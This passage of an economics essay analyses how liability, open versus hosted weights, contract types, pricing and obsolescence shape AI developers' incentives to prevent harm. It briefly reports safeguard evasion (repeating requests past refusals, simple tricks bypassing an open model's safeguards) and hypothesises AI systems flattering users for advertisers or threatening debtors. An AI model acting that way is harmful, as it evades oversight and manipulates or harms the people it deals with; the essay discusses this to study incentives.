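Raising χ would correct careless release better than it would correct needless restriction. Suppose a host refuses to help a hospital's security team, and attackers using another company's model then break in. In Commey's model, that break-in adds to J because harm grows when attackers are better equipped than defenders. But the hospital would struggle to make the host pay for refusing to help.

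### A flaw that harms only outsiders

Suppose fraudsters could use a model that is good at writing fake invoices to take $50 million from people who have never dealt with its developer (these figures are invented too). A developer that hosts the model can build a filter for $2 million, but the filter also blocks some honest accounting work, which drives away customers worth $3 million in profit. The filter therefore costs the developer $5 million in total and prevents $50 million of harm. The developer comes out ahead only if χ, the share of that harm it would otherwise have paid for, is above 10%.

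Fear of losing customers gave the host a reason to fix the wrong medicine doses, but here it gives the host a reason not to make the repair.

A developer that plans to publish the weights has to act before release. Suppose it spends $5 million on training the ability out of the model. Some fraudsters will restore the ability by fine-tuning, so the training prevents only $40 million of the harm. The developer saves money overall only if χ is above 12.5%.

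Neither developer acts if both expect to pay for 3% of the harm, and both act if they expect to pay for 30%. The method of delivery changes the decision only when the share they expect to pay for is between 10% and 12.5%.

That narrow range depends on the figures, especially on both developers knowing about the flaw in time. If the open-weight developer learns of it a month after release, it can publish a repaired version for $2 million. But fraudsters have no reason to install the repaired version, so it might prevent only $4 million of harm. The repair is then worth its cost to the developer only if χ is above 50%.

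Or suppose the developer thinks before release that there is a one-in-four chance the model has the flaw. Spending $5 million then prevents $10 million of harm on average, and again χ has to be above 50%. A host can wait to see whether the flaw turns up, though some people will lose money while it waits.

| Developer's situation | Cost of acting | Harm prevented | Acts only if χ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
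| Host, flaw known | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Open weights, flaw known before release | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |
| Open weights, one-in-four chance of a flaw before release | $5 million | $10 million on average | 50% |
| Open weights, flaw found after release | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |

The claim that who pays for harm matters more than how the model is delivered works well for dangers a developer can foresee. It works much less well for unforeseen dangers, because a lot then depends on how much harm the developer can still prevent after discovering them.

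Delivery can also affect χ. A host's logs may link a fraud to an account, but the developer has no record of what someone does with a private copy, and the victims may never find out which model the fraudster used. That could make χ higher for hosts, although the law, insurance and contracts can raise or lower it in either case.

### When attackers can get the capability elsewhere

The invoice example assumes that stopping misuse of one model stops the fraud, but a fraudster might have a substitute, meaning another model or route that provides roughly the same capability. Commey's list of routes includes stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, and distillation (training a new model on a hosted model's answers). An attacker could also wait for another company, perhaps abroad, to publish a model that is as good.

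Commey's main result is about who finds a substitute faster when a developer restricts its AI model: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, or the many ordinary defenders who maintain software and networks. The paper assumes, for each group, a constant chance of finding a substitute each month. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years.

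In the illustration, attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Commey chose these rates to show how the model works, not as estimates, and says the available evidence doesn't settle either group's real rate. With these rates, attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders 50%. Defenders would still find one first about 42% of the time.

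Commey compares the groups over the long run by adding up the time each can expect to have the capability, again giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. So restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With the illustrative rates, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, an advantage of a little over two months. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, both get 2.86.

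Publishing the weights removes the attackers' advantage but also gives them the capability sooner. It also helps opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal one or train their own. And defenders could be the ones who find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, so after one year a release has added 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

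Commey then compares four policies:

- hosted or otherwise controlled access
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of weights with safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Each option is best for society under some of the model's settings. At the starting values, early access for defenders is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access is best when misuse by opportunists is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

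When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, release with safeguards came first in 44% of them and controlled access in 18%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Over a wider set of ranges, controlled access came first in 32% of combinations, nearly as often as release with safeguards.

All these rankings are the planner's. A developer with a χ near zero wouldn't care how severe misuse was or how quickly attackers found substitutes, except where they affected its profit, so it could make the right choice only by luck. The right policy varies with the danger, and a developer that doesn't pay for the harm has no financial reason to vary its policy. This seems to me the best argument for putting payment first that can be drawn from Commey's paper, though Commey doesn't make it.

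Better measurements would also help the planner, but they are hard to get. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt et al., 2026) presents a related game about when to release a model. Landolt and colleagues couldn't observe the relevant AI capabilities directly, so they had a panel of language models estimate them from benchmark results.

### What economic models of openness leave out

Economists have studied the profit side of Commey's formula, π, in more detail. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that chooses how open to make a general-purpose model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another company then adapts the model for a particular field, and the two share the revenue.

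A more open model earns its developer a smaller share of that revenue but a better reputation. It also saves the developer hosting costs, because the other company runs the model. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness and fines developers that fall short.

Qiu and colleagues find that a developer tends to close its model as the model gets better, because a strong model brings in plenty of revenue without outside help. In one worked case without regulation, the developer sets openness at just 0.01. A developer with a weaker model may open it partway so that others will improve it. A fine for staying closed changes the developer's choice only if it is large enough compared with the revenue from staying closed. Otherwise the developer pays the fine and changes nothing, much like a host with a low χ.

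But the fine in this model is for being too closed, and its size doesn't depend on how much harm the developer's AI causes. Safety enters only through the cost of releasing the AI, which includes managing its risks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat openness and performance as generally beneficial, and that a regulator would also have to consider safety. They leave competition between several developers for later work.

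*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines competition between two developers. An established developer sets a fee and a level of openness, and a business customer adapts that developer's model to build an application. A rival later offers another model, and the customer decides whether to switch. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to stay, though anything the first developer has published, such as tools and technical details, reduces the cost of switching.

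When experience matters little, the developer charges a high fee, opens the model fully and accepts losing the customer. When experience matters more, the developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer may cut the fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is more open.

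In this last case, a rule requiring full openness can leave users worse off. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and raises its price. The customer may then invest less in the application.

The setup leaves out harm to outsiders and holds the quality of the underlying model fixed, so the developer never decides how much to spend on safety. Still, the result matters for the argument that revenue keeps hosts careful, because a customer who has used one model for years may put up with failures that would drive a newer customer away.

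Both papers show developers opening and closing their models for reasons unrelated to danger. Xu and colleagues cite Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. If such decisions follow profit, openness and secrecy don't reliably show how much a developer cares about safety. Neither paper states how large χ would have to be to change the decision.

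### How close the free substitutes are

The best evidence on substitutes concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the four-to-seven-month gap that Hedlin cited by matching the best open models with older closed models that performed about as well. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

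The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on these tasks. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack through a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

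AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulations also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in them might still fail against a well-protected company.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

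The gap varies among later models. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tests on turning software flaws into working attacks, it never achieved full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

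Z.AI then released GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that its cyber ability matches that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported this estimate in October. It combines cyber results differently from AISI's estimate, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's estimate, found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026.

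Commey warns against using these gaps as the attackers' waiting time in the model. Each gap is only the time between two release dates. An attacker still has to get the open model running and use it against a real target, and may also have stolen or bought access to something better long before.

### Whether a host still has reason to refuse

A free substitute makes strict safeguards more expensive for a host, because honest customers blocked by a filter can leave, as Hugging Face did.

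Refusing a customer can also prevent less harm if the customer has a substitute. Suppose a customer worth $100,000 in profit asks for help that looks like preparation for an attack, and the host expects the attack to cost outsiders $2 million. If the customer has no alternative, refusing prevents the whole $2 million, and the host gains from refusing if χ is above 5%. If the customer would use an open model and still do 80% of the damage, refusing prevents only $400,000, and the host gains only if χ is above 25%.

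The higher threshold applies only if the host pays for the difference its decision makes. Commey's formula works this way because it compares total harm under one policy with total harm under another. If the host instead pays a share of all the harm people do with its model, its liability doesn't depend on what the attacker could have done elsewhere. Refusing still removes a $2 million harm from the harm the host is liable for, so the threshold stays at 5%.

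Charging developers only for the difference they make has another problem when one model can substitute for another. Two free models might each let fraudsters steal the same $50 million. If one were withdrawn, the fraudsters would use the other, so neither developer would pay, even though the fraud needed at least one of the models. Charging the developer of whichever model the fraudsters used avoids this problem, provided someone can find out which one it was.

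A host's refusals probably prevent the most harm when its model is new and no free model is nearly as capable. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for this reason. The company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number overstates the protection gained, by an unknown amount, because finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it and users install the repair.

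Commey's model gives a rough estimate of how much a few months' head start helps selected defenders, assuming the head start ends when an open rival appears. At the model's illustrative rates, they have about a 50% chance of putting protection in place within four months and before attackers find another route. With seven months, the chance is 63%. If defenders worked at a fifth of that speed and attackers found substitutes about four times as fast, defenders would have only an 11% chance even with a full year.

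Fasano and colleagues say the head start is now over, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and so has an interest in this comparison, though AISI had also met little resistance from the earlier open models it tested.

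It's less clear how much harm has followed. Lambert wrote in October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert also describes how Epoch AI used the model to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, so a capable free model doesn't immediately cause all the harm it makes possible.

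A host still has some reason to refuse harmful requests after a comparable open model is released. Many would-be attackers won't bother to set up an open model, especially one that needs expensive hardware, so a refusal may be enough to stop them. But the host gains little from preventing an attack unless it would have had to pay for the damage.

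## Does paying for performance make suppliers take more care?

Courts and regulators can make a supplier pay for failures, and a customer can do the same through its contract. Under a performance-based contract, the customer pays for the time the product works or the results it produces, so the supplier loses income when the product breaks down. A supplier on a time-and-materials contract is paid for the labour and parts in each repair, so it can earn more from a product that breaks often.

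Two studies have used manufacturers' service records to test whether suppliers take more care when failures cost them money, and their results conflict. When the manufacturer bore more of the cost of failure, aircraft engines were more reliable, as one would expect, but hospital scanners failed more often.

### Aircraft engines

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) studied 763 engines that Rolls-Royce maintained for 62 customers between 2002 and 2007. Some customers paid for labour and parts at each repair. The others, who had about 79% of the engines, paid a fee for every hour flown, with a guaranteed minimum, which gave Rolls-Royce a reason to keep those engines working.

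Guajardo and colleagues measured reliability by the average number of flying hours between removals, when someone takes an engine off an aircraft for repair or scheduled maintenance. In a 2009 draft, they reported an average of 3,369 hours for engines on performance contracts and 3,712 for the rest, so at first sight the contracts seemed to make reliability worse.

But customers choose their contracts, and an airline that expects to work its engines hard has more reason to choose one that covers repairs. Its engines would need more repairs under any contract. To correct for this, the researchers used two linked equations. One estimated how likely each engine was to have a performance contract, given its model and the size of the customer's fleet. The other estimated the contract's effect on reliability, allowing for unobserved traits that might influence both the choice of contract and reliability.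 Without the correction, but allowing for an engine's age and model, a performance contract appeared to reduce the time between removals by 255 flying hours, whereas the corrected estimate was an increase of 790 hours.

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* puts the improvement in reliability under performance-based contracts at 25% to 40% in its published version, compared with 10% to 25% in the draft. Suppliers may have scheduled maintenance more often or worked more carefully each time, and the published data fit both explanations.

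I am cautious about the size of the effect because the correction reverses the result. After allowing for similarities among engines with the same owner, the draft's 90% confidence interval ran from 32 to 1,548 hours. The correction assumes that fleet size has no effect of its own on reliability. If large airlines look after their engines better, the estimate is too high. The draft also had no cost data, so it couldn't show whether the extra reliability was worth what Rolls-Royce spent on it.

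### Hospital scanners

*Contracting in Medical Equipment Maintenance Services* (Chan, de Véricourt and Besbes, 2019) uses records for 712 MRI and CT scanners at 441 hospitals. The manufacturer maintained all of them, and each came with a standard warranty, usually for a year. When the warranty ended, 74% of the operators chose a full-protection plan, which covered all repairs for a fixed annual fee, and 21% chose a basic plan, under which they paid for labour and parts at each repair. The remaining 5% chose an intermediate plan, which the study excluded.

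The warranty period shows how much selection there was. In its last three months, when every hospital had the same terms, scanners that would later get full protection already failed 1.6 times a month on average, against 1.1 for those that would go on the basic plan. (A "failure" here is any fault the hospital reported, including strange noises.)

Chan and colleagues therefore paired scanners of the same type whose failures under warranty had followed nearly the same pattern over time. They also balanced the two groups by location, customer size, installation date and past repair costs. This left 94 pairs, or 188 of the original 712 scanners. As a check, they pretended that the warranty had ended three or six months early, and found no significant difference between the groups before the plans started.

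Once the plans did start, scanners with full protection had:

- 33% more failures
- 80% more site visits
- 54% more hours of repair labour
- 125% more spending on spare parts

The estimates are imprecise. The standard error for failures implies a 95% range of roughly 6% to 69%.

For each reported failure, the manufacturer made 55% more visits to hospitals with full protection, even though it paid for those visits itself and could fix many faults remotely. Once on site, its engineers did about the same amount of work under either plan. Chan and colleagues suggest that the engineers' own motivation or the company's culture might explain the extra visits. Suppliers evidently sometimes do more for a customer than the contract rewards, though in this case the extra visits didn't prevent failures.

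Hospitals with full protection probably took less care of their scanners. The researchers inferred this, without observing it directly, after finding no sign that those hospitals used their scanners more or reported more trivial faults. Their data on use covered only 22 scanners, so heavier use may still explain part of the difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Both contracts make the manufacturer pay for repairs, but only the engine contract pays it more when the equipment works. The customers also have different incentives. An airline with free repairs still loses a great deal when an aircraft can't fly. Guajardo and colleagues cite estimates as high as hundreds of thousands of dollars a day for a large passenger jet. A hospital also loses something when its scanner is out of use, but full protection removes the repair bill, which may have been its main reason to handle the machine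 gently.

Roels, Karmarkar and Carr (2008), in *Contracting for Collaborative Services*, offer a theory that could account for both results. They model a job, such as a consulting project, in which the result depends on effort by the buyer and the supplier, and neither can observe the other's effort without paying to monitor it. Economists call this double moral hazard. Leaving out luck, the result is

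output = x^α × y^β

where x is the buyer's effort and y is the supplier's. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the result responds to each party's effort. They add up to less than 1, so doubling both efforts less than doubles the result.

A performance-based contract gives the supplier a share of the result and leaves the rest to the buyer. A larger share makes the supplier work harder but gives the buyer less reason to work. If the result depends equally on both parties, with α and β both 0.25, the best split is half each. Each party then gets half the benefit of its extra effort but bears the full cost. The model's equations imply that each puts in only a quarter of the effort that would be best for them jointly, and that they produce half as much as they would with that effort. Their combined gain, after costs, is 75% of what it would be under full cooperation. If the result depends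 more on the supplier, the supplier should get a larger share, such as about 62% when α is 0.2 and β is 0.4.

The published version of *Contracting for Collaborative Services* says that time-and-materials contracts are best when the result responds more to the buyer's effort, fixed fees that depend on performance are best when it responds more to the supplier's, and performance-based contracts are best when it responds equally to both.

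Both studies could be right. Rolls-Royce does specialised maintenance and can redesign parts, while airlines decide how hard to work the engines, so it makes sense for a contract to give both a stake in reliability. With scanners, daily handling by hospital staff may matter more, in which case it is better for the hospital to pay for repairs. But neither study measured how much each side's effort affects reliability, so this explanation is untested.

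An AI model's usefulness also depends on both the host, which trains and repairs the model, and the customer, which writes the instructions and checks the answers. A law firm that trusts its host to prevent invented citations may stop looking for them, much as a hospital with full protection may stop worrying about its scanner. A firm that runs open weights itself is more like a hospital on the basic plan, because it pays for its own failures. But it may have nobody to call for help, whereas the hospital could still call in the manufacturer.

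Roels and colleagues found that when many customers share one supplier's work, each tends to do less and rely on the others. A customer who carefully documents a flaw in a hosted model helps its other users but may get very little in return.

### Work that nobody measures

Engine removals and scanner failures are easy to count, but it is much harder to count the attacks a model's safeguards prevented or to measure how thoroughly a developer looked for rare dangers.

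Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this matters for pay. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics said that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Teachers could also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

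In the main version of the model, how burdensome the work is depends on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. If an important task is hard enough to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure everything else well.

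Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered changing the job instead of the pay. An employer can restrict activities that compete for the worker's attention. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others.

Suppose an AI host promised a large customer that its model would answer within two seconds and pass 95% of the customer's tests, and had to refund part of the fee if it fell short. Engineers would have good reason to work on speed and on those tests. They would have less time to check whether a stranger could use the model to plan a burglary, because no payment depends on the answer. The host could give that work to a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on sales. That would keep the team focused on misuse, though managers could still ignore its findings.

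Roels and colleagues similarly conclude in a draft paper that performance contracts work badly when the available measure differs from what the customer wants, and better when the parties can split a complicated project into small pieces with clear results. Much office work can be split this way, but a requirement not to help anyone cause a disaster can't be.

Performance contracts may also suit established products better than new ones. According to *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts*, earlier research showed their advantages for established products whose reliability everyone knows. A newly released AI model is different because its developer has tested it for months, while the customer has barely tried it.

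### Paying a chemical supplier to sell less

Industrial chemicals are a closer example of harm to outsiders, because spilled or discarded chemicals can hurt people who never bought any. A supplier paid by the litre earns more when its customer wastes the product. Under chemical leasing, the customer pays for the work the chemical does, such as each square metre of metal coated, so the supplier can earn more if the job takes less of the chemical.

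The OECD's *Economic Features of Chemical Leasing* (2017) gives the example of a company that silver-plates 20 trumpets a day. This takes 4 litres of a highly hazardous silver cyanide solution, which the company buys from a supplier for €200. It also pays €100 to deal with the rinsing water. If its workers spill some of the solution, the company has to buy more, and the supplier earns more.

Now suppose the supplier runs the plating and charges €25 per finished trumpet. It receives €500 a day and spends €200 on solution and €100 on wastewater, which leaves €200. If it finds a way to halve its use of both, its costs fall to €150 and its profit rises to €350. (The example is simplified. It counts the whole €200 from the original sales as profit, as if the solution had cost the supplier nothing.)

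A third of the supplier's €150 saving comes from the wastewater charge. Without that charge, the supplier would have no financial reason to use less water, like the washing-machine firm that doesn't pay for its pollution. A supplier could also switch to a smaller amount of a more poisonous chemical, so the German Federal Environment Agency's criteria for chemical leasing forbid replacing a chemical with a riskier one.

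The measured results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because they come mainly from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which adopted the scheme in 2003 and promotes it with support from the Austrian, German and Swiss governments. UNIDO's national centres help companies negotiate the contracts and sometimes monitor the results.

UNIDO's *Chemical Leasing within industrial and service sector cleaning operations* (2015) reports that chemical use fell in every case it examined, by 10% to more than 80%, and that waste fell by up to 98%. UNIDO's *Experiences & Results* describes an Egyptian maker of electrical equipment that used 20% less powder coating and produced 5% less waste.

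UNIDO, which promotes the scheme, is open about the limits of its 2015 study. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the contracts, because the direct causes were changes such as better machinery, different chemicals and closed systems that reuse them, all of which companies could adopt under other contracts. The study had no comparable baseline data and didn't compare leasing with other service contracts. It also covered companies that had chosen to take part, so it has the selection problem that the engine and scanner studies tried to correct.

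UNIDO concluded that real gains depended on linking payment to environmental targets chosen for each case. Companies used targets for workers' health less often. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is a reason to worry about that, because a supplier that earns money by cutting waste may give less attention to the air its workers breathe.

The OECD report also describes a looser American arrangement called chemical management services, in which a supplier manages a customer's chemicals. General Motors was among the first companies to try it. The supplier's pay usually doesn't depend on what the chemicals achieve, so handing over the work doesn't by itself remove the supplier's incentive to sell more chemicals.

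Chemical leasing is still uncommon. Possible reasons, according to the OECD, include liability risks, customers' fear of losing know-how to the supplier, and suppliers' reluctance to make all the investments. Close cooperation can also make the companies dependent on each other.

### What each way of charging for AI rewards

AI companies charge in several ways, and many combine them. The table shows how each method directly affects the seller's income, assuming that prices exceed running costs and that the seller doesn't have to compensate outsiders.

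| Way of charging | More use | Errors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Gains | Gains from repeated attempts, but may lose the customer | Gains from the use that causes it |
| Subscription | Loses, because the fee stays the same | Loses computing time on repeated attempts, and may lose the customer | Loses only the computing time |
| Advertising | Gains | Gains if the user stays to try again, loses if the user gives up | Gains from the use, but may lose advertisers after a scandal |
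| Per completed task | Gains if the tasks succeed | Loses from errors the customer catches | Gains if the harmful act counts as success |

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Charging by the token resembles a time-and-materials contract, because the customer pays for the work whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose, using invented figures, that for each attempt at a programming job the host spends $1 on computing and charges the customer $1.50 for tokens. If the model succeeds half the time, a finished job takes two attempts on average and brings the host $1 in profit. If the host improves the model so it always succeeds the first time, its profit per job falls to 50 cents.

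Now suppose the host charges $3 per finished job, the average the customer paid before. The host still makes $1 per job with the unreliable model, but it makes $2 with the improved one. Charging by the task gives the host a direct reason to prevent errors, just as charging by the trumpet gives the chemical supplier a reason to prevent spills. Competition can give a host that charges by the token a similar reason, because customers who compare the cost of finished jobs will prefer the better model. Customers who look only at the price per token may not notice the difference.

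Charging by the token also gives hosts a reason to overstate how many tokens they used. The host counts the tokens, and the customer may be unable to check the count. Many models produce long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and a host can bill for this text without showing all of it. A host that added 10% to a $100,000 bill would collect another $10,000 at no cost, and the customer would struggle to prove the overcharge.

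Having a reason to cheat doesn't show that any host does. But Roels and colleagues' model suggests why the difficulty of checking matters even between honest companies. In that model, a time-and-materials contract can work very well apart from the cost of checking the supplier's effort, and it gets worse as that cost rises. Open weights make some checking easier. Developers who release weights usually also publish the program that divides text into tokens, so a customer can recount the tokens in any text the host lets it see.

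A monthly subscription removes the host's reason to inflate the usage count. But because the fee is fixed, the host can save money by shortening its answers or quietly using a cheaper model, and customers may not notice for months. A fixed fee does have the advantage that Holmstrom and Milgrom saw in a fixed wage, which is that it doesn't draw the host's attention toward any one measured result. That helps only if the host has some other reason to do the unmeasured work, such as its reputation, its staff's beliefs or a legal duty.

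When advertising funds a model, the people who use it are not the people who pay for it. Advertisers want attention or sales, so the host gains by keeping users in conversation, including by flattering them, and may also gain by recommending an advertiser's product over a better one. An error that annoys users will drive some of them away, but a pleasant, wrong answer about which loan to take could profit both the host and the lender.

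When a host earns money for each completed task, its incentive to take care depends largely on how the contract defines "completed". A company that sells automated customer service might count a complaint as resolved when the person stops writing. It would then earn the same whether the person got help or gave up.

Payment by completed task can also be the worst arrangement for outsiders. Suppose a host's AI system phones people about unpaid debts, and the host earns a fee for each debt collected. Threats might well get more people to pay, and those people never agreed to the contract. A host that charged by the token would earn money from the same calls, but wouldn't earn extra when a threat worked.

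A contract could give the host a reason to protect outsiders, as in the chemical example. The client could deduct money from the host's fee for every justified complaint about a threatening call, just as the wastewater charge takes money from the plating company's supplier. But the client also profits from the debts that the threats help collect, so it has little reason to ask for such a clause unless it has to pay for the harm itself.

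If an open-weight developer's licence gave it a share of other companies' hosting revenue, the developer would also earn more as use rose, including harmful use. But only the company hosting the model could see the abuse and stop it.

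## Does keeping ownership lead to better products and careful use?

A supplier that keeps ownership of a product can have a stake in how well it lasts, even without promising anything about performance. A car-hire company that buys flimsy cars has to replace them itself. But its customers may drive the cars harder than they would drive their own. Keeping ownership could therefore make the supplier more careful and the user less careful. Hosting an AI model also separates the owner from the user.

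### Why a seller may want its products to wear out

Buyers who know how long a product will last pay less for one that wears out quickly, so it isn't obvious why a company would make one. In *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, Bulow (1986) found that monopolists have a reason to do so, even when customers are fully informed.

A company that sells machines this year will want to sell more next year, and will cut its price to do so. The lower price reduces the value of the machines already sold, but the customers who own them bear that loss. Customers expect this and pay less in the first place. The seller can therefore gain by making machines that wear out sooner, because fewer will be in use next year, so the later price will stay higher and customers will pay more now. A company that rents out its machines doesn't need to make them less durable for this reason. It still owns them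 all, so it bears any fall in their value and has reason not to oversupply the market.

Bulow gives a two-period example. In each period, the rental price of a machine is $100 minus the number of machines in use. A machine costs $20 to build in the first period, however long it lasts, and $10 to build in the second.

A monopolist that rents builds 45 machines that last for both periods, charges $55 per machine per period and earns a total profit of $4,050. A monopolist that has to sell builds 40 machines and designs half of them to fail after the first period, even though durable ones would have cost no more. In the second period it builds another 35, so 55 are in use, and its total profit is $3,725.

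The same figures show why the seller doesn't build 45 durable machines too. If it did, it would gain in the second period by building another 22.5 (the model allows fractions), which would lower the rental price from $55 to $32.50. First-period customers would expect this and pay only $87.50 for a machine instead of $110. The seller would make about $3,544.

The firm that rents out its machines makes them more durable than the seller does, but its customers are worse off. After paying, customers gain a total of $2,025 from rented machines and $2,312.50 from sold ones, because the seller eventually puts more machines on the market and charges less.

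Competition weakens Bulow's argument and can reverse it. A company's surviving machines meet some of next year's demand, so its rivals may produce less. In one version of the model, n identical companies compete on quantity, and durable machines are neither better nor worse value to produce than short-lived ones. Each company then builds a fraction (n² − 1)/(n² + 1) of its machines to last, which is zero for a monopolist, 60% with two companies and 80% with three. If companies compete on price instead, durable machines may lead rivals to cut prices, which gives each company a reason to make its machines less durable.

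Bulow also predicted that a dominant company would move from renting to selling as rivals appeared. Between 1970 and 1983, sales rose from 27% to 58% of IBM's revenue and from 22% to 46% of Xerox's. But changes in tax law had also made leasing less attractive, and Bulow described the figures as only loosely consistent with the theory. *Leasing and Selling* finds that even a monopolist does better to sell everything if sold units lose value much faster than leased ones.

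Several companies compete in AI, and weights don't wear out, so the monopoly result is little help in predicting how long a model will last. But in AI too, a company has no direct stake in the value of products that now belong to someone else. Bulow thought obsolescence might depend mainly on how often a company releases new versions and how compatible they are with old ones. Textbook publishers, for example, seem to put too much effort into making each edition incompatible with the last, since they don't bear the loss to people who own used copies.

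Software also lets a company shorten a product's life after selling it. Arbuzov, Kerman and Tenev (2025), in *From Planned to Dynamic Obsolescence*, model a monopolist that sells a device and can later try to change its lifespan with an update. In their model, the monopolist always tries to shorten the lifespan so that more customers have to buy again. Customers expect this and pay less for the device, so the monopolist would earn more if it could commit at the start not to do it.

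Arbuzov and colleagues cite the case of Apple, which a French regulator fined €25 million for slowing down older iPhones without telling their owners. They also cite researchers who think some updates that slowed the phones were necessary to spare ageing batteries.

A host can use the same access to repair a model or to make it worse, but an open-weight developer can't do either to copies that other people hold. The host could reassure customers by promising to keep a particular version available until a set date, much as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest warranties and buybacks for devices.

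### When the owner takes old products away

One argument for leasing is that the company gets its machines back and can lease them again, so it makes fewer new ones. But the company may prefer to get rid of the returned machines instead, as Agrawal, Ferguson and colleagues point out in *Is Leasing Greener Than Selling?* (2012).

In an invented example, a company gets back 100 leased copiers and could make $1,000 on each by leasing it again, or $100,000 in total. But 30 of the customers for these used copiers would otherwise lease a new one, which would earn the company $4,000 each. Leasing the used copiers would therefore lose it $120,000, so it does better to scrap all 100. If the company had sold the copiers, their owners could have resold them without its consent.

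Agrawal and colleagues measured environmental impact over a product's whole life, including production and disposal. They found that leasing can be worse than selling even when the company puts every returned machine back on the market, and that it can be better when the company removes machines halfway through their lives. Disposal fees can also increase the total impact under some conditions.

Mahmoudzadeh (2023), in *Comment on “Is Leasing Greener Than Selling?”*, found an error in the selling part of the model. The published solution violated one of the model's constraints, on how customers of different types divide between the options. The corrected results have the same general form, with thresholds that determine when selling is greener or more profitable than leasing. But the thresholds published in 2012 are wrong, so they are unreliable for judging a particular product.

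An AI host that retires an old model is in a similar position to the copier company. The old model may be cheap and good enough for many customers, so while it is available they have less reason to pay for the new one. If the host withdraws it, they have to switch. With open weights, customers can keep using the old model as long as they have machines to run it.

The parallel fails in several ways, though. Scrapping a copier wastes the machine and requires building another, but when a host retires a model, the same chips can run the new one. Customers of a retired model can also switch to a competitor or to open weights, which limits how much the host can gain by forcing them onto a new model.

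The most important difference between retiring a model and scrapping a copier is that retiring a model can protect outsiders, if its safeguards are weaker than its replacement's or if people have learned how to get past them. A host that retires such a model to sell more of the new one does outsiders some good without intending to. Its customers may be worse off, because they must retest software they had tested with the old model. Outsiders may also be worse off if the new model is more capable of causing harm.

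### New York's leased taxis

Bulow observed that renting is impractical for some products, such as cars, because the rental company has trouble monitoring the damage each driver does. New York's taxis provide a way to measure this problem, because some drivers own their taxis and others lease them. Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, compared all the city's long-term lessees with its owner-drivers.

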